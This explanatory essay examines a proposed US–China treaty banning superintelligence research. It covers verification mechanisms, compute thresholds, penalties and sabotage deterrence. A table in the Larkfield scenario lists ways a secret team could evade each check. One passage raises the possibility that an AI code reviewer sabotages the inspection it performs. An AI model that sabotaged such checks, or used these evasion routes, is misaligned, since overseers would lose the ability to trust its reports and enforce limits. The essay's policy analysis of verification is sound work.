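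Researchers could also come close to making a mirror organism without intending to. Laboratories have good reasons to make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. In March 2026, a UN scientific advisory board found that scientists had built several basic parts of such an organism, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, according to BBC Science Focus. Further progress could make it cheaper to assemble a whole organism and allow more people to try.

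### How AI compares

The table compares these cases and germline editing with superintelligence. The entries on capability describe the situation when each ban or campaign began.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Biological weapons | Mirror life | Germline editing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the forbidden act clear? | Mostly | Disputed | Depends on purpose | Yes, for a living cell | Yes, for a pregnancy | Disputed |
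| Would outsiders notice a violation? | Probably only if published | Probably only if published or after an accident | Often not | Uncertain | Often not | Disputed |
| Who could do it? | A small but growing number of laboratories | Specialist virology laboratories | Many states | Nobody yet | Few at first, then many laboratories working with clinics | Nobody yet, but a few companies are closest |
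| How much money is at stake? | Little in 1974, much more later | Little | Little | Little | Little so far | An enormous amount |
| Does it have military value? | Little at the time | Some | Disputed | Disputed | Very little | Disputed, but probably high |
| Is partial progress useful? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for defence | Yes, for drugs | Yes, for research | Yes, and very profitable |

Some violations of a ban on AI research would be easier to detect than others. A huge training run needs a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, but a small experiment with a better training method might look like any other program. For mirror life, Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect it, but nobody can test this on a real mirror organism.

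People also disagree about a technology's military value. American officials already had nuclear weapons and doubted that germ weapons would be reliable on a battlefield, since wind can blow germs the wrong way and infections take days to develop. Soviet leaders thought germ weapons were worth a vast secret programme. Trump treats superintelligence as a race to be won, whereas Sobel expects it to threaten every country. Sobel may be right about the finished system, but governments could still race for it if they thought they could control it. Weaker systems that can hack or plan operations also have obvious military uses.

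Scientists disagree about the value of gain-of-function research. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, said in 2017 that the experiments help people stay ahead of nature. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that they had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness" for a pandemic. If Lipsitch is right, society lost very little by pausing the experiments.

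### Have people really given up tempting technologies?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) against the idea that someone will inevitably build any technology that is valuable enough. Her counterexamples include recombinant DNA, human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, which many countries have restricted or avoided despite its benefits. She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though this common bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

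Grace also questions whether countries would be in an arms race over AI. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains an advantage. But if the first superintelligence would probably kill its makers too, each country does better by not building it, whatever its rivals do. Several mirror-life researchers seem to have changed their minds for much the same reason. The argument depends on countries agreeing about the danger. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1% may still race, and it may race harder if it thinks a more careless rival would otherwise get there first.

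Sceptics can explain most of these examples by weak demand or good substitutes. Couples can test embryos instead of editing them, and countries without nuclear power can burn gas. Armies had other weapons, and virologists could often use safer methods. The strep A vaccine supports Grace's argument better, because the need was great and the restriction lasted for decades. But most deaths from strep A were in poor countries, so drug companies stood to make little profit and had less reason to fight the restriction.

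The pause on recombinant DNA experiments counts against a simple version of the sceptics' view, because scientists badly wanted to do the experiments and stopped anyway, though they could expect to resume soon. None of the five precedents in the table is a ban that everyone obeyed for decades despite strong demand. Five cases are too few to prove that such a ban is impossible, but none of them is a clear precedent for one.

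The strongest point against the analogy is that partial progress towards superintelligence is very useful. A mirror enzyme can become a drug without anyone building a mirror cell, and an embryologist can learn a lot without starting a pregnancy. Both fields have a recognisable last step that a law can forbid. AI has no such agreed step, and companies can sell each more capable model. In October 2025, a share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Genentech, one of the first companies built on recombinant DNA, raised $35 million when it went public in 1980, five years after the moratorium had ended. Companies and investors with so much to lose would have strong reason to lobby for exceptions to an AI ban.

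The best point in favour of the analogy is that few organisations can build the most advanced AI. They need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Biologists in 1974 needed much cheaper equipment, and the Soviet Union could hide weapons work in buildings that looked like vaccine plants. Governments that wanted to stop the largest AI projects would have far fewer places to look. That advantage will shrink as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

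## How could inspectors find forbidden AI research?

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a huge secret training run, but they could easily miss a few people testing a new idea on eight chips. To find a project that small, they would depend mostly on insiders who disclose it and on checks inside the companies that employ the experts. Some of these checks intrude much further into people's work and conversations than counting chips does.

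### Why research is harder to watch than training

A large training run is hard to hide because of its electricity use and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but would need cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. They cite a program for detecting data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

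A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as an ordinary business, of which there are millions. Sales records help at every size, since public data already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The two researchers can't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide even a site with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult.

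Research can need far less equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could repeat in about an hour and a half.

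These estimates are probably too low, because papers rarely mention failed experiments. Many ideas that work in small models also fail in large ones, and researchers need more chips to find out which. Barnett found that the hardware behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year. At that rate, it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That growth would help inspectors, but researchers who had to hide would have a strong reason to use less hardware.

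If nobody restricts research and methods keep improving about threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need only 100 in a little over four years, few enough to fit in the container.

Developers may not need to keep their chips in one place. Data centres normally connect chips at 400 gigabits per second or more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes newer methods that could in theory train a large model over connections slower than 100 megabits per second, a speed many homes have.

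### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore relies on both chip controls and research restrictions. The chip controls include the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 operations and 16 H100s, plus a ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.

The research restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Some of the restricted work would be prohibited and the rest only monitored. Member countries also couldn't help with prohibited research elsewhere by funding, teaching or publishing it.

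Many projects would fall near the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. A faster way to train a model on X-rays, for example, may also be a faster way to train a chatbot. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide such cases and answer researchers' questions. It would report to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move the boundary immediately for 30 days, which could make a legal project illegal.

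Scher and colleagues think governments can monitor this research because few people can do it. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with that many people, but the estimate would be too low if the next breakthrough came from outside today's methods.

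Neither government is ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual start that they call hypothetical. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to check each other's chips, and the treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely. The plan's weakness is that AI methods would keep improving during the first three stages, which Scher and colleagues themselves argue makes the eventual treaty harder to enforce.

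### Who might cheat, and 28 ways to check

The treaty contains fairly little on how to verify its research restrictions. Scher (2026), who co-wrote the treaty, tried to fill this gap in a June paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The paper leaves open which research to ban and covers only how governments could check that it has stopped.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centres. A known AI company that generally obeys the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might break the rules. Academics or small groups might continue because they believe in the work, but with few resources they would probably progress slowly unless they found a completely new approach. Scher expects that criminalising the research would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level,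 though he calls this figure speculative.

He sorts his 28 mechanisms by what they target:

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that have declared themselves high-risk | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Chips that owners have declared | 5 | Review of training methods, scanning of what people ask AI models |
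| The spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms and for models able to do AI research |

Scher informally ranks the mechanisms within each group by their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28 don't involve checking anything, but he includes them because they would still give other countries some reassurance. For example, leaders could declare publicly that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it.

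### Getting people to talk

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. An engineer who learns that her employer has a hidden cluster of chips could report it through a secure channel, anonymously if she likes, and investigators would compare her account with sales records and electricity bills. If the report led to a fine, she would get a share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

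*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, which suggests that staff on a secret AI project might report it if they came to fear what they were building. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering wrongdoing. But between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection and rewards of 10–30% for AI whistleblowers.

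Their sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it can't show how often everybody keeps quiet. Among the cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years, which is a very long time in AI. Whistleblowers might also be rarer in a government project whose staff are loyal and afraid of prison. A reward based on fines wouldn't tempt them much, since a government is unlikely to fine itself. Other countries could pay them directly, but Scher and colleagues warn that this may look like paying people to betray their country.

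Whistleblowing intrudes little on privacy because, unlike interviews and job tracking, it doesn't require anyone to watch people who obey the rules. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on something similar, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Officials could also track where these people work. If a dozen leading researchers left for an unknown company, the move would raise questions.

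Tracking would miss talented newcomers, and a well-prepared researcher can lie in an interview. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, though he notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He would use even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further, which could put innocent people under investigation because they were nervous.

Intelligence agencies can look for unreported projects. They might intercept messages, recruit informants, or notice unusual hiring or payments for chip rentals. In an earlier catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart judged that human sources such as spies, leaks and interviews could be ready in less than a year. Agencies looking for a weapons programme can usually search for unusual materials or factories, but Scher says that AI research has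 no notable physical trace except its chips, and it needs relatively few of them. An agency with access to a foreign company's messages could also steal its trade secrets.

Once officials have a credible tip, they need to get into the building. The draft treaty gives the host country 24 hours to admit inspectors and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher's later paper suggests following the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection. No member of that convention has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful country.

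### Looking inside companies

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review highest among the checks on declared organisations. An AI would search all of a company's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, for forbidden work. It could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the program to anyone. Human inspectors would get involved only if the AI flagged something.

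Having an AI review a company's code protects trade secrets fairly well and could catch a violation on the day somebody writes it. But the AI can't catch code it never sees, and inspectors would struggle to prove that the company had submitted everything. Somebody could also disguise the code or trick the AI. The AI might even sabotage the check, a possibility Scher takes seriously.

Resident auditors could look for what the software misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company, auditors could attend meetings, compare experiments with researchers' registered plans, and ask why a team's work didn't match its description. The draft treaty would have the United States and China supply the auditors. A Chinese official might then work inside OpenAI and an American one inside DeepSeek, and both companies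 would probably worry more about industrial espionage than about the treaty.

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders access voluntarily, though to assess safety rather than to enforce a ban. In September 2026, frontier companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the companies ignore their findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. If a cooperative company hesitates to give full access to assessors it chose, it will probably resist inspectors from a rival country much more strongly.

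The auditors also have to understand what they see. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A ban would slow AI development, which might give auditors time to catch up.

Companies could go further and put monitoring software on every work computer, or make researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Spies and weapons designers already accept such conditions, but most AI researchers never agreed to them. Scher ranks secure rooms last among his 12 measures for declared organisations.

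### Checking chips for new ideas

Researchers working in secret would eventually want to use their discoveries in a large model, and most large clusters would be under supervision. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. Such a method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if the research took place somewhere else.

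The draft treaty has a stricter version of this check. Before any run above 10^22 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval, after confirming that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The developer must let officials see all the code and training data, though inspectors may not take any data away. The check would miss a discovery that its owners used only on hidden chips.

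Inspectors could also scan people's conversations with AI models for signs of forbidden research. Many companies already scan conversations for other banned uses, so adding AI research to the list would be easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covered every conversation. This measure would also affect by far the most people, because software would have to scan everyone's messages, including those of students and patients, to find a few researchers.

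All this assumes that inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) says they could confirm either that chips only run permitted models, which would support a complete halt to training, or that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue. Controls built into the chips might eventually do some of this checking. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, thinks that the technical tools aren't ready and that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

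### Twenty people at Larkfield

Suppose the treaty is in force. Larkfield still runs old models for its customers on 1,000 declared H100s, and it has a licence to develop small models that read medical scans. Twenty of its staff secretly start testing a banned training method on the same chips. They run 30 experiments, each using 10^20 operations, a hundredth of the level that requires approval. The whole cluster could finish all 30 in less than an hour.

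| Mechanism | What might give the team away | How the team could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Nothing, because every run is far too small | No need to |
| Automatic monitoring of chips | Jobs that don't look like Larkfield's usual work | Disguise them as medical experiments |
| AI review of code | An unfamiliar training method | Keep the code off the company's systems |
| Resident auditors | People who achieve very little on their registered projects | Do the legal work as well |
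| Scanning of AI conversations | Requests for help with the banned method | Use a downloaded model on a private computer |
| Signed statements from staff that no forbidden work is under way | A colleague who refuses to sign | Tell nobody outside the team |
| Interviews | Answers that contradict each other | Rehearse |
| Whistleblowers | Any of the twenty, or a colleague who overhears them | Recruit only people they trust |

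The team could evade any one of these checks, but evading them all at once would be difficult. The code has to reach the declared chips, and monitoring software might detect it on the way. Twenty people who each do two jobs will look tired or fall behind, and a good auditor might ask why. Code review would probably be the quickest way to catch a careless team, but a whistleblower would be more likely to expose a careful one.

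The team could avoid the checks on declared chips by moving to an office with eight H100s, which the treaty lets Larkfield keep outside monitored facilities as long as nobody uses them for prohibited training. The 30 experiments would take less than five days there, and the chips would draw about 8 kilowatts, as much as three electric kettles. Inspectors would have to rely on the team's colleagues, a search of the office or one of the twenty.

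If the method works, the team will want to try it on a bigger model. A run of 10^23 operations on the declared cluster would need approval, and the inspectors would see that the method wasn't on the list. With 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, the same run would take about 73 days, and inspectors might never hear of it. A run of 10^24 would take two years. Even if inspectors caught the team scaling up, twenty people would still know the method. The treaty would therefore be quite good at stopping Larkfield from quickly turning the discovery into a large model, but much worse at stopping the discovery.

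### When AI does the research

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. Researchers could use them to run experiments, and to run AI models that generate ideas and write the code. As long as research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit some, and any of them might talk. Once AI systems can do the work alone, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so inspectors would have no staff to interview and no chance of a whistleblower.

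That may happen soon, since Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, already leads about a quarter of the company's research. Scher sees one advantage in this change, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers that inspectors don't watch.

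He therefore suggests preventing anyone from developing AI systems that can do this research. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But as with unbounded agents, nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Governments would also have to stop thieves from copying the capable models that companies already have, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

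He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin soon, but several of the methods for checking chips still need a lot of development. No one knows how much extra time a research ban would provide, either. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work how much a ban could slow the fall in the number of chips that inspectors need to find.

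### The cost to everyone else

Critics object that a government able to track researchers, read code and scan conversations could use that power against its opponents. Scher agrees that this is a major risk, citing political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They propose to limit abuse by giving officials narrow powers, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

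Their reply makes sense if superintelligence is close and the treaty would stop it. If either assumption is wrong, people would lose privacy and gain little in return. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest in China, where people would need them most, because citizens there have few ways to challenge official surveillance. China's government is one of the two that would run the system.

Researchers would also lose some freedom to publish, because Scher's list includes official review of sensitive research before publication. He cites American rules that make nuclear weapons designs secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with them. In 1979, the US government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether those rules violate the right to free speech.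 AI researchers publish much more openly than weapons designers, often while the work is still in progress, so the same rules would disrupt many more people.

Even supporters of a ban don't expect monitoring to work forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or that somebody would get round the ban. It suggests using the time before then to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, to give them a better chance of building superintelligence safely. It warns that trying to stay at today's level permanently would probably require "draconian control of people’s thoughts and activities".

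## What happens if a company or a state breaks the ban?

If inspectors miss a secret project, it can continue until somebody exposes it or it succeeds, so the legal limits have to be strict enough that a project could cheat for several years without succeeding. Courts can punish a company that is caught, but no court can make the United States or China stop, so the threats against states extend to sabotage and air strikes.

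### How long could a secret project last?

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project. The chance that it stays undiscovered for *n* years is then 0.7^n, which is 34% after three years and 17% after five. To bring the five-year figure below 5%, inspectors would need a chance of discovery of just over 45% each year.

Nobody knows how likely a secret project is to be discovered in any given year. In Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases, continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, which matches a constant 21% chance of discovery each year. At that rate, nearly a third of secret projects would last at least five years. The true rate could be lower, because the sample leaves out wrongdoing that nobody exposed.

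More than one group may break the ban. If three groups start independently and each has a 30% chance of being stopped each year, there is a 72% chance that at least one is still working after three years.

### Why compute limits weaken

How much a secret project can achieve in that time depends largely on how fast AI methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests to place AI models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is C = k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed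 for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, so six is only a rough central estimate.

A second illustration is a model that needs 10^25 operations today. If progress cuts that number sixfold a year, the same capability will need about 2.8 × 10^23 operations in two years. If research restrictions slow the reduction to twofold a year, it will need 2.5 × 10^24. Running at full speed, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities could finish the smaller run in about seven months, but the larger one would take five years.

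The decay could be much faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year in 2023–2025, depending on how one averages the results. The table shows how soon, at each rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would fall below the treaty's thresholds for a ban (10^24) and for approval (10^22).

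| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until the run fits under 10^24 | Time until it needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (illustration, with research restrictions) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |
| Threefold (the draft treaty's assumption) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 3 months |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1 year 3 months | 3 years 10 months |
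| 16-fold (MIRI's lower estimate) | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI's higher estimate) | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months | 1 year 8 months |

MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. They are relevant to a violator who wants to copy today's best models, but they probably overstate how fast a secret project could surpass those models.

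On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the recent growth in AI capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

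Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures. He also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

A forum user called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another replied that it covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure is worse news for California's law, which uses that threshold, than for the draft treaty, whose cap is a hundred times lower. But it suggests that the treaty's cap is closer to the frontier than many people assumed.

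A secret project might not need to train a model from scratch. It could start with a model that anyone can download and try to improve it with further training. As an example of how much later training can add, Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

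### How far short of danger should the limit be?

Suppose a dangerous model would need 10^26 operations with today's methods. A cap of 10^24 operations would then leave a hundredfold safety margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts log *M* / log *g* years. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the hundredfold margin lasts 2.6 years, and a secret project with a 30% chance of being discovered each year has a 40% chance of staying secret that long. If the compute needed halves each year, the margin lasts 6.6 years, and the project's chance of staying secret that long is 9%.

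Without restricting research, governments would need a lower cap to get the same 6.6 years. At sixfold progress, they would need a margin of about 150,000-fold, which means a cap of roughly 7 × 10^20 operations. Eight H100s can do that many in a day, so the rule would cover a great deal of ordinary university research. A compute limit meant to last therefore needs some restraint on research as well.

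The margin also has to allow for unexpected discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would immediately use up more than a year of the margin, even at sixfold progress a year, and inspectors might have no warning.

It is plausible, though uncertain, that restrictions could slow progress to twofold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute, so limits on chips would slow the improvement of methods too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

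On a logarithmic scale, twofold progress a year is about 39% as fast as sixfold. By this formula, governments could slow progress that much by cutting research compute by 88%, even if every researcher kept working. If labour and compute both fell to 10% of their earlier levels, the top of Scher's guess for the effect of criminalising the research, methods would improve only about 1.2-fold a year. But this calculation leaves out the labour that AI systems can supply, and a secret project could run many copies of a capable model.

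### When a company gets caught

A company that expects to make enough money from forbidden work may treat a fine as a business cost. Suppose Larkfield expects a banned training method to earn £200 million over three years. ControlAI's British draft would fine it up to £40 million. With a 30% chance of getting caught each year, Larkfield has a 66% chance of getting caught within three years, so the expected fine is at most about £26 million. Losing its models and hardware could cost far more, but managers sometimes take large risks with their investors' money.

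Unlike a fine, which the company can pay, a prison sentence falls on managers personally. It also gives the engineers who would do the work a personal reason to refuse. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so raising the maximum from 20 years to life would probably do less than hiring more inspectors.

Harsh penalties can also make violations harder to discover, because people who have already broken the law have more reason to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. They also point to an international centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Governments could do the same for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban, which may be cheaper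 than monitoring them.

Licences give an established company something to lose. If Larkfield earns most of its money from a licensed model that reads medical scans, a regulator can threaten to revoke the licence without having to prove a crime to a jury. The threat would mean little to a start-up with no legal products, which might also be more willing to break the ban.

The compulsory insurance in Khanna's plan would reward careful companies with lower premiums, but no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion a year. If its developer's policy covered $1 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out only $1 million a year, so the premium would hardly discourage anyone. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate crimes. Insurance is therefore more useful against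 carelessness in legal work than against companies that knowingly break a ban.

A company could also move to a country without a ban. To prevent this, the draft treaty would require each member to stop any part of a forbidden project on its own territory. A company in one member country could not, for example, hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and could stop those countries from renting chips over the internet.

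These rules would make it hard to move a huge training run, but a small research team could emigrate and work with eight chips. Competitors abroad could also continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China made a pact that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

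### When a state gets caught

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate. It can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

This procedure might work against a smaller country that depends on trade. It is much weaker against the United States and China, because either could presumably veto a finding against itself. A government can also decide that breaking the ban is worth the sanctions. After leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

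The treaty therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

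Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Members would promise not to retaliate against a "measured" attack. That promise seems easy to break, since a government that has lost a data centre is unlikely to agree that the attack was measured. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do.

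A member could leave the treaty only after giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that planned to race would probably cheat secretly rather than give a year's warning.

### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. It dismisses a voluntary moratorium as "toothless", because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and states could not check that their rivals had stopped. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would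 expect this, none would try.

A rival would escalate in steps, beginning with spying, then secretly damaging training runs or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with software and then with missiles. Its most extreme option would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A state could bury a data centre to protect it, but construction would take three to five times as long, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it.

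For this to work, states need to know when a rival is getting close. Early-warning systems can usually detect a missile launch, but AI progress is gradual, and a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that monitoring rival projects, choosing the threshold for an attack and signalling intentions are all hard.

Public data would be a poor trigger for enforcement. Ho and colleagues simulated whether their capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. It often detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to decide what to investigate. Secret data would be better but harder to get. Even Anthropic did not let most of METR's best evidence be published, and a foreign military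 project would reveal far less.

Covert sabotage can also fail to deter anyone. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps a saboteur hide, but a victim that thinks the failure was an ordinary bug will fix the bug and carry on. Sabotage also works less well against ideas than against data centres, because researchers who have discovered a more efficient method still know it after an attack and may need a smaller data centre next time.

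Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies. They also propose AI code review, much like Scher's. With these additions, their plan needs much of the verification that a treaty would. It may still be easier to start, since it doesn't require rivals to sign anything first.

### What would the United States and China gain?

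Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America is well ahead. If he is right, the United States would give up a great deal by joining a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that America would lose its technological lead under their treaty.

Some American analysts think the country could slow down and still keep an advantage over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A ban would take away the research lead, but America could still run many more copies of existing models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American restraint would also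 slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

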